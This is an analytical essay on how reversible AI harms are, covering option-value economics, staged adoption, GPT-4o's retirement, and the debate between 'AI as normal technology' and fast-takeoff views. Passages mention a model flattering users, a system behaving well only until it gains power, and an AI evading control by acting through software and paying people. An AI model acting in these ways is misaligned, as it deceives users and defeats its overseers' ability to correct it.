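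The users delayed the retirement by six months but could not prevent it. In that time OpenAI gave its newer models settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, partly because free users could not choose it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that 0.1 per cent was about 100,000 people. Some of them tried to train imitations through the API, the service for software developers, where OpenAI still offered the model. The delay did not matter much for an overly agreeable chatbot, but a similar delay would matter a great deal if a company had discovered that a popular model was dangerous.

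### What blocks reversal

AI harms differ in what stops people from undoing them.

| Obstacle | Example | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Death | A medical system recommends a fatal dose | Compensate the family and prevent a repeat |
| Copied information | Weights, private records or passwords leak | Change the passwords, but not the records or the weights |
| Dependence | Schools or firms reorganise their work around a system | Switch back, at a cost that rises with time |
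| Entrenched power | The people who benefit control the decision to reverse | Use courts, elections or competitors, if these still work |
| Loss of the repairers | The staff or institutions that could fix the damage are gone | Rebuild them, if anyone still knows how |

Whether a leak can be undone depends as much on the kind of information as on the number of copies. A stolen password becomes useless once its owner changes it, but a patient cannot change a leaked medical history. It is harder still to reverse a developer's loss of control over an AI system that keeps itself running.

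People can remain dependent on a system after discovering that it does harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that once schools use language models widely, it may be impossible to remove them even if they turn out to damage learning. Pupils would object, and teachers may have thrown away the lessons and exams that worked without the models.

Harm from entrenched power may be technically easy to reverse, but the people who could order the reversal would lose by it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. The problem is worse if the AI system also weakens whoever could overrule its owners. Voters can reverse most policies at the next election, but they lose that ability if a policy lets the government decide who wins.

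Losing the people who could repair a harm can also make it permanent. Staff who remember their patients can reconstruct some of a hospital's lost records, but not if the hospital has replaced those staff with the system that failed. Human extinction is the extreme case, since it would leave nobody to repair anything.

### Degrees of irreversibility

A deleted file with a backup is easy to restore, and a death can't be undone. Most harms fall in between and can be undone with some time and money. Suppose an AI system takes over the work of 20 people who assess insurance claims. After a month, all 20 are still at the company and could return to their old jobs the next day. After three years, only five are left. To go back, the company would have to hire and train 15 people, which might take six months and cost £20,000 each, or £300,000 in total.

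The insurer would probably call that an expensive reversal. If the 20 people had sorted emergency calls for an ambulance service, the staff, training and price would be the same, but the harm would be irreversible because people would die during the six months.

A deadline can also create a short period when harm is easy to reverse, such as the days before the trades of the 2010 flash crash settled. A company that keeps the previous version of a model running for a month after an update gets a similar period. So does a firm that keeps a few staff in practice at the old way of working, although it pays for their time every year whether or not it needs them.

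### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists began to calculate the value of reversibility in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody knows how much future generations will value it. Once developed, the land cannot become wilderness again, so only preservation keeps both choices open. If people may learn more in the meantime, preserving the land has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. This is a form of option value, the expected gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. It exists even for people who care only about the average outcome and not about risk.

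Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

The same reasoning applies to business. Pindyck (1990) points out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that a firm usually cannot get its money back after building a factory, but can usually build the factory later. Dixit and Pindyck developed this idea in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, which treats the chance to invest like a financial option, the right to buy something later without having to. A firm that invests today gives up that right. A firm should therefore sometimes turn down a project that is profitable on average, because waiting would be more profitable.

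Suppose a school system is considering an AI tutor for every classroom. The tutor has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, for a benefit of 10 in some common unit, and a 30 per cent chance of damaging learning, for a loss of 20. A trial elsewhere will show which is true. If the schools wait for the result, the delay reduces the benefit of a safe tutor to 8.

| Choice | Tutor is safe (70%) | Tutor is harmful (30%) | Expected value |
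|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Wait, and adopt only if it is safe | 8 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Adopt now, and undo it if it is harmful | 10 | −3 | 6.1 |

Adopting now with no way to reverse the decision is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. That is better than never adopting, so officials who compared only those two choices would adopt now. But waiting is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, because the schools avoid the loss of 20.

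The last row assumes that the schools can remove a harmful tutor at a total loss of 3, including the damage done before they notice. Adopting now is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1, slightly more than the 5.6 from waiting. The ability to undo the decision adds 5.1 to the value of adopting now. Officials who are determined to adopt at once should therefore accept a loss of up to 5.1 to secure it, for example by keeping the old textbooks and training teachers to work without the tutor. Officials who would otherwise wait should accept a loss of no more than 0.5, the difference between 6.1 and 5.6.

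The value of adopting now also depends on whether the schools could remove a harmful tutor. They might fail if parents and pupils protested, as GPT-4o's users did. If the chance of success is only 80 per cent, adopting now is worth about 5.1, which is again less than waiting. With these numbers, officials should adopt now only if they are more than about 90 per cent sure that they could reverse the decision, and an untested plan rarely justifies that much confidence.

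### When waiting is the wrong choice

Waiting is valuable in this example because the trial always gives the right answer. If the schools learned nothing from it, they would face the same risk a year later for a smaller benefit, and adopting then would have an expected value of 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 20 = −0.4. They would do better to adopt now or drop the idea.

The trial does not have to be very good, however. If it never raises a false alarm, waiting is better than adopting the tutor irreversibly as long as the trial would catch a harmful tutor at least 23 per cent of the time. So even crude testing can justify a delay when the possible loss is large and permanent, but this does not justify a pause without tests. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that investing is worthwhile only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected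 value of the information gained by waiting.

Delaying the use of an AI system can also do permanent harm. Suppose a diagnostic system has a 70 per cent chance of preventing 500 deaths a year and a 30 per cent chance of causing 1,000 deaths before doctors notice the fault and switch it off. On average, a year's delay would prevent 300 deaths that the system would have caused, but allow 350 that it would have prevented. Both kinds of death are irreversible, so irreversibility alone does not favour delay here.

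A company or country can also permanently lose its lead. And waiting does not avoid a harm that others would cause anyway. Schools can wait if a rival school system's decision would not affect their pupils. But if a competing laboratory would release an equally dangerous model anyway, and everyone would suffer the consequences, the careful laboratory bears the loss of 20 whether it waits or not. Waiting is then worth −0.4, the same as if the laboratory had learned nothing.

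The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has written about irreversible environmental harm, accepts the option value argument but warns that precautions can be irreversible too, since they use up money and sometimes cause deaths. He also describes a second meaning of "irreversible", the loss of something that nothing else can replace, such as a species. Option value gives a reason to wait only when more information may arrive, whereas the loss of something irreplaceable can be a reason for caution even if no more information will. The worked example doesn't show this difference because it measures every outcome in the same unit.

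Another technical limit is that the original results are clearest for all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less today in exchange for more tomorrow.

### Adopting a technology gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman extend this reasoning to a whole economy, in which each sector can switch to a new technology at a different time. The new technology improves faster than the old one but may have a hidden danger. If the danger appears, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they keep suffering damage.

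A sector should switch when

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × lasting loss if it cannot switch back.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the current probability that the danger exists (μ) starts at 20 per cent, an existing danger would appear at a rate (λ) of 5 per cent a year, and the chance that the sector cannot switch back (η) is 50 per cent. The chance of a permanent loss beginning in the first year is small, at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or half a per cent.

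As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the danger does not exist. If it did exist, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing within 20 years. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore lower the probability that it exists from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent, so more sectors can safely switch. The sectors with the least to lose switch first, and adoption starts slowly and speeds up later.

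In the illustration, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent, it takes about 40 years before every sector should use it. If it improves by 3.8 per cent, it takes almost 60, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. The faster improvement still justifies an earlier start in the safest sectors (after about nine years instead of 18, according to the formula), but the most dangerous sectors should wait longer.

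The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on how much weight the model gives to distant losses, and they are not forecasts. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at 2.6 per cent has a present value of about 71. If it grows at 3.8 per cent, the present value is 500. A difference of 1.2 percentage points changes the result sevenfold, and few people would base a policy on a number that sensitive. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the true values are very uncertain and call for caution in using their results.

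Their conclusion about private firms depends less on the exact numbers. A firm counts the damage to its own business but only some of the damage to others, so it adopts too early. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order, if the uses that most harm society do little damage to the firms themselves. A tax on using the technology can slow adoption, but a single rate cannot correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a rule that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and bars the most dangerous ones until people know more about the risks.

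### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and thinks it suits drugs and building materials better than AI. Many AI harms depend on how people react. Researchers can measure in a laboratory how often an AI tutor makes mistakes, but they would struggle to measure there what happens to a generation of pupils who have always had one.

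In Gans's own model, people discover a harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose a system brings a benefit of 2 in each of two periods if it is safe and a loss of 5 in each if it is harmful, with a 30 per cent chance of harm. On average it loses 0.1 in a single period, so a cautious planner would reject it. But using it in the first period can reveal a harm in time to stop before the second. The table assumes that first-period adoption by half of users gives a 50 per cent chance of discovering any harm, and that everyone adopts in the second period if none has been found.

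| Adoption in the first period | Total value if it can be reversed | Total value if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, then or later | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.6 | 0.225 |
| Everyone | 1.3 | −0.2 |

If users can abandon the system, it is best for everyone to try it at once and find out quickly. If they can't, full adoption is worse than doing nothing, but partial adoption is still worthwhile. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about how people learn, and their advice is much closer when adoption is hard to reverse. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans accepts that AI's unintended effects will probably be hard to reverse and recommends small experiments while the damage can still be limited. Similarly, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that a regulator first decide whether a system needs a restricted trial, then use the results to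 decide whether to release or withdraw it.

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 partly supports Gans. The update had passed the company's automated tests, and two days of public use revealed that it made the model too flattering. But OpenAI had already tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Because of their response, the company overruled some expert testers who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Developers learn from real use only about what they measure, and users' approval doesn't reliably show whether a model flatters them too much.

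Learning from use also works badly for harms that develop slowly. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious within three days, but users' attachment to the model took months to form and became clear to OpenAI only when the company tried to remove it. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

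Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes a similar dilemma in AI regulation. Governments that act early may discourage useful inventions or fix bad rules in place, but if they wait, they may lose the chance to act. The paper proposes that governments start building their capacity to intervene now, before anyone knows which rules will be needed. This sacrifices less than a ban and is useful under most outcomes, but officials with the skills to intervene must also be willing to do so against the opposition of people who depend on the system.

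Collingridge did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply and quickly when problems appear. Gans similarly suggests that governments should fund research on several AI designs, even if one dominates the market. If the dominant design proves harmful, banning it is much easier when a working alternative exists. Like insurance, this research costs money every year, and most of the alternatives will never be needed.

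Collingridge's advice is easiest to follow when deciding whether to publish a model's weights. A developer can offer a model on its own servers first and publish the weights a year later, but it cannot take the weights back once they are published. The drawback of waiting is that, during that year, outside researchers cannot study the model fully and defenders cannot run it privately, the way Hugging Face ran an open model after the July 2026 intrusion. The developer also learns less from the year than it might expect, because users of a hosted model cannot strip out its safeguards and show what it would do without them. The developer would have to test that itself, by retraining copies as a criminal might and measuring what they can do.

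## Whether physical and social obstacles give people time to respond

Some researchers think friction, meaning physical, legal, economic and social obstacles, will slow AI down even if developers choose not to delay it. A drug has to pass trials, a factory needs land and power, and a hospital has to retrain its staff before they can use a new system. If such obstacles also slow the harm that AI can do, people will have time to notice mistakes and correct them.

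### The argument from friction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this case at length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the title does not mean that AI is unimportant. They expect it to transform the economy over decades. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

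1. A new AI capability changes little until companies build it into products and people use them.
2. Physical, legal and organisational limits slow this process, most of all where mistakes are dangerous.
3. AI can do harm on a large scale only after people have deployed it widely or trusted it with important decisions.
4. People therefore have time to notice mistakes and correct them.

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the US bar exam. The exam mostly rewards remembering the law, but much of a lawyer's work, such as preparing filings, has no single right answer. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release.

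Development and adoption also slow down where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a US supplier of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could safely expand road testing only a little with each improvement. AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself, needed only a few hours because losing a game harms no one.

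Even safe technologies can take a long time to bring benefits. Electric power did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think organisations hand over power in stages. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let a similar system run a factory.

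The conclusion also assumes that early mistakes resemble later ones and that people use the time they get. The first assumption would be false for a system that behaved well only until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that testing and monitoring can handle. As for the second, the FAA did not use the 97 days it had before the second 737 MAX crash.

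*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later work by the same authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies the argument about slow adoption to jobs and the economy. It does not apply the argument to deliberate misuse, because a criminal "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". For misuse, it relies on the claim that defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers do if governments invest in them.

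### The case for a fast takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a much faster course of events in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in minutes, hours or days, which leaves people almost no chance to respond. He relates the speed to two quantities:

rate of improvement = effort spent on improving the system / difficulty of improving it.

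Once an AI system does most of the research on itself, the research effort grows with its ability. If improving the system stays equally difficult, its ability doubles at a regular interval. If the difficulty halves each time ability doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A first doubling of six months would be followed by one of three months and one of six weeks, and the whole series would fit within a year. Limits on computers and energy would eventually stop this growth, but it might stop well beyond human ability.

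*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published in April 2025, also has AI progress speeding up sharply once AI automates AI research. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), writers from both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything a top human can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI within ten years would not be normal. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from real-world experience, at the pace the real world allows.

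A takeoff slower than the one Bostrom describes could still overwhelm institutions. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI can be abnormal without taking off that fast. If AI went far beyond human ability over two years, a legislature that needs 18 months to pass a law would have time to pass one but not to correct it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system cannot remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. Their opponents think it could get around many of these obstacles by acting through software, where it needs nobody's permission, and by getting people to do what it cannot do itself.

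Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They do not count charitable giving as a test because people often give willingly, so an AI that raised more donations than a human fundraiser would not disprove their prediction. But an AI with money might not need to be unusually persuasive. It could pay a courier or a technician the normal rate for a job that looked ordinary, and taking the job would be in the worker's interest.

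AI might also shorten the physical steps. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay co-written by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with current physical technology the robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things to order. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses standard data on US industry and similarly estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

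These estimates assume that AI can already do all the thinking that people do. Actual robot production is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* estimates that it doubles about every three years on average and expects little acceleration until new factories open. The current supply of precision gears would limit humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, 30 times present output. Reaching that limit would take about 15 years if output doubled every three years, and about five if it doubled every year.

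Even if output doubled every year, people would have ten years before it had grown a thousandfold. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the possibility of output doubling every week, in which case the same growth would take ten weeks.

### Evidence from laboratories and offices

The best direct test of physical obstacles so far is a trial that compared what beginners could do in a laboratory with and without AI. Researchers had worried that language models which beat experts on biology tests might help beginners make dangerous organisms. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet only. They attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed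 the core series, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

The trial shows that this process was still very hard for beginners with the models of mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI helped, because even if AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent. Across the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models are more than a year old, and the results do not apply to trained biologists, who already have the practical skills.

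AISI found a larger effect at an earlier step. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI models and the internet as with the internet alone. AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. A plausible reading of both sets of results is that AI makes planning much easier, while manual skill and practice remain necessary. Better models might still shorten the practice, for example by working out from a photograph why a culture failed.

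Surveys of American firms show friction in ordinary business. The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI since 2023. Fortune (2024) reported the early results, and the Federal Reserve (2026) and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported later ones.

| Period | Firms using AI | What the survey asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 3.7% | Producing goods or services |
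| February 2024 | 5.4% | Producing goods or services |
| Mid-2025 | About 9% | Producing goods or services |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 17% to 20% | Any business function |

The jump at the end comes at least partly from the survey's broader question. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) calculates that adoption grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, before the wording changed. At that rate the share of firms using AI doubles about every 16 months. Firms have also predicted their own adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent planned to be using AI within six months, and about 9 per cent were using it by the end of June. Regulators who watch such surveys would have some warning of a surge.

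Counting firms can make AI adoption look slower than it is, because most firms are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, but that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. According to Allen, about 41 per cent of people in another survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. If both surveys are right, many people use AI at work before their employer has decided whether they should, and so without the checks that are meant to slow adoption.

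Most of that use may be light. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These surveys count both a worker who asks a chatbot to tidy an email and a firm that lets an agent pay its suppliers as users. They do not show how many firms let AI take actions such as making payments, which matters more for the speed of harm than the total number of users.

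### Evidence from software

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, when a company makes a capability available, from diffusion, when people change how they work because of it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its launch, but they argue that this figure reflects curious people trying something new. They add that ChatGPT then took about a year to reach 200 million. However, OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

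Deploying a model is enough to cause some harms. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o reached the model's users within two days because they had already adopted the product and didn't have to install anything, retrain or decide to trust the new version. After a product has spread slowly for years, a failure can therefore reach its users very quickly.

AI's ability to break into computers has also grown much faster than firms' use of AI. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. The share of firms using AI takes 16 months to double. In that time, at 4.7 months per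 doubling, the hacking tasks become about ten times longer.

The same models attacked simulated networks, starting with some access already inside. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. Claude Mythos Preview also completed a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. A simulation cannot show how a real security team would react, but the July 2026 intrusion, which escalated in under 13 hours, gives some idea.

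Software attacks face fewer obstacles than work in a factory or laboratory, partly because the victims have already done the slow work of buying and connecting computers and now depend on them. Copying a program costs almost nothing. A hacker also learns within seconds whether a command worked, while a biologist may wait days to see whether cells have grown.

Attackers can also tolerate failure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect unreliability to hold AI back in important jobs, but a thief might accept a tool that worked three times in ten, which a hospital would certainly reject. If each attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent. Good monitoring removes some of this advantage, because the first failed attempt may alert the defenders before the second.

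AI companies also seem to face little friction in adopting AI for their own software work. Binder reports that researchers at leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. This kind of adoption matters most for Bostrom's formula because it contributes to building the next model.

### When obstacles slow the response

Obstacles also slow the people trying to stop a harm, so they give people more time to respond only if they delay the harm more than the response. Suppose a harm would become irreversible after ten weeks and the response takes eight. If new paperwork doubles both times, the responders finish after 16 weeks, four weeks before the harm becomes irreversible. If AI then cuts the time the harm needs back to ten weeks, and the response still takes 16, they finish too late.

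In computer security, obstacles often delay defenders more than attackers. Attackers can use a new AI model on the day they get it, but a school has to find money for better protection and a hospital cannot switch off its records system whenever a patch arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are most at risk, and criticise the US government for accumulating procedures that make it slow to help them. They also point out that US air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

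Governments can move quickly when one order to one company is enough. According to Binder, the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of the model's hacking abilities. Such an order gains only limited time. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are at most a few months behind the best ones.

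The most useful obstacles slow attackers and hardly affect anyone else. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can check each request against a list of dangerous sequences. This is little trouble for honest customers, but a would-be attacker has to find another supplier or learn to make the DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such checks, along with tracking of dangerous materials, partly because both measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

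### When competition removes obstacles

Permits, safety tests and human approval are obstacles that people chose and can remove. A firm that requires staff to check every action of an AI agent may lose customers to one that does not.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that competitive pressure to cut safety is an old problem with a known remedy. American clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboats and mines all cut safety to compete, until regulation made companies pay for the harm they caused. More recently, regulators revoked the licence of the self-driving car company Cruise, which had expanded aggressively, and its more cautious rival Waymo pulled ahead. Injuries from cars are easy to trace, however. Where harm is harder to trace, as with social media, they accept that competition has been stronger and regulators have been slow. Many of the older regulations also came only after people had died,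 sometimes over decades.

Their analysis leaves out military AI, where the pressure to remove obstacles is probably strongest. A government that lets a weapons system act without approval may gain seconds over an enemy, and no regulator has authority over both sides. For civilian AI, they expect little racing between countries to weaken safety, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allowed them.

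Rapid industrial growth would weaken that restraint. If one country's robot industry doubles every year and another's every three years, after six years the first has grown 64-fold and the second fourfold. In *AI 2027*, governments respond to this kind of pressure by creating special economic zones where companies can build robot factories without the usual permits. Authoritarian states would find it easier to take land and ignore objections. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such states would have an advantage in an industrial race, and whether they could win it even after losing the race to build the best AI.

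### Comparing the slowest steps

A harm cannot happen faster than its slowest necessary step. An attack might need four weeks of planning, six weeks to obtain materials and ten weeks of laboratory work. If AI cuts the planning to an hour, the total falls from 20 weeks to about 16, and only speeding up the other steps can shorten it much further. A response is limited in the same way, so each kind of harm needs two estimates, one of how long the harm takes and one of how long the response takes. The times below are rough estimates for conditions in 2026.

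| Domain | Slowest step in causing harm | Slowest step in responding |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Finding enough people or programs to sell: minutes | Valuing a troubled bank's assets before lending to it: hours or days |
| Computer networks | Finding a way in: hours, or seconds if the flaw is known | Getting every owner to patch or repair machines: days to months |
| Biology | Making the organism: weeks or months of skilled work | Developing and distributing a vaccine: most of a year for COVID-19 |
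| Manufacturing | Building factories: a year or more | Passing laws: months or years, though cutting off power takes hours |
| Politics | Gaining office or changing many minds: months or years | Winning a court case or the next election: months or years |

Physical and social obstacles help most in manufacturing, because a factory is visible, takes a long time to build and needs electricity that others can withhold. In markets and networks, these obstacles mainly hinder the response, so people have had to rely on automatic halts and filters.

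Laboratory work is slow, but the time it provides is useful only for preventing an organism's release. Far fewer obstacles slow its spread afterwards, and cases can double every few days once people are infecting one another. Slow laboratory work also delays each attempt without limiting how many people try. If 5 per cent of beginners succeed and AI encourages 100 to try, about five succeed, even if AI taught them nothing in the laboratory.

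How quickly a political decision can be made depends on how many people have to agree. Persuading millions of voters takes months and leaves evidence, but a president can order an attack within minutes based on one false report. An AI system that advised a few powerful people could therefore avoid most of the obstacles that slow mass persuasion.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

In *Common Ground*, both camps expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing tests within a few years but drew different conclusions from this, so test scores will not show which camp is right. A more informative test would be to put an AI system into an unfamiliar job, such as managing a small warehouse, and see whether it learned the work in days without special training. If it did, that would be evidence against the claim that AI must learn each trade slowly from the real world.

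Other disputes are about measurable quantities. A larger laboratory trial with current models would show whether beginners using AI still get stuck at the practical steps. Production records will show whether robot output keeps doubling every three years or speeds up. Surveys could ask firms which actions they let AI take without approval, and how many hours a day it works.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI learns to improve itself. But evidence that it is doing so might come too late to use. In the example where the whole series of doublings fits within a year, someone who waits to see three doublings, each faster than the last, has six weeks left before the series ends.

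Some of the disagreement is about values. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view partly a recommendation about how to treat AI. They want capable models to be widely available so that defenders can use them and no company gains too much power. People who fear a fast takeoff would limit access to them. Better data would show how likely each danger is, but people would still have to decide whether they would rather risk sharing models too widely or restricting them too much.
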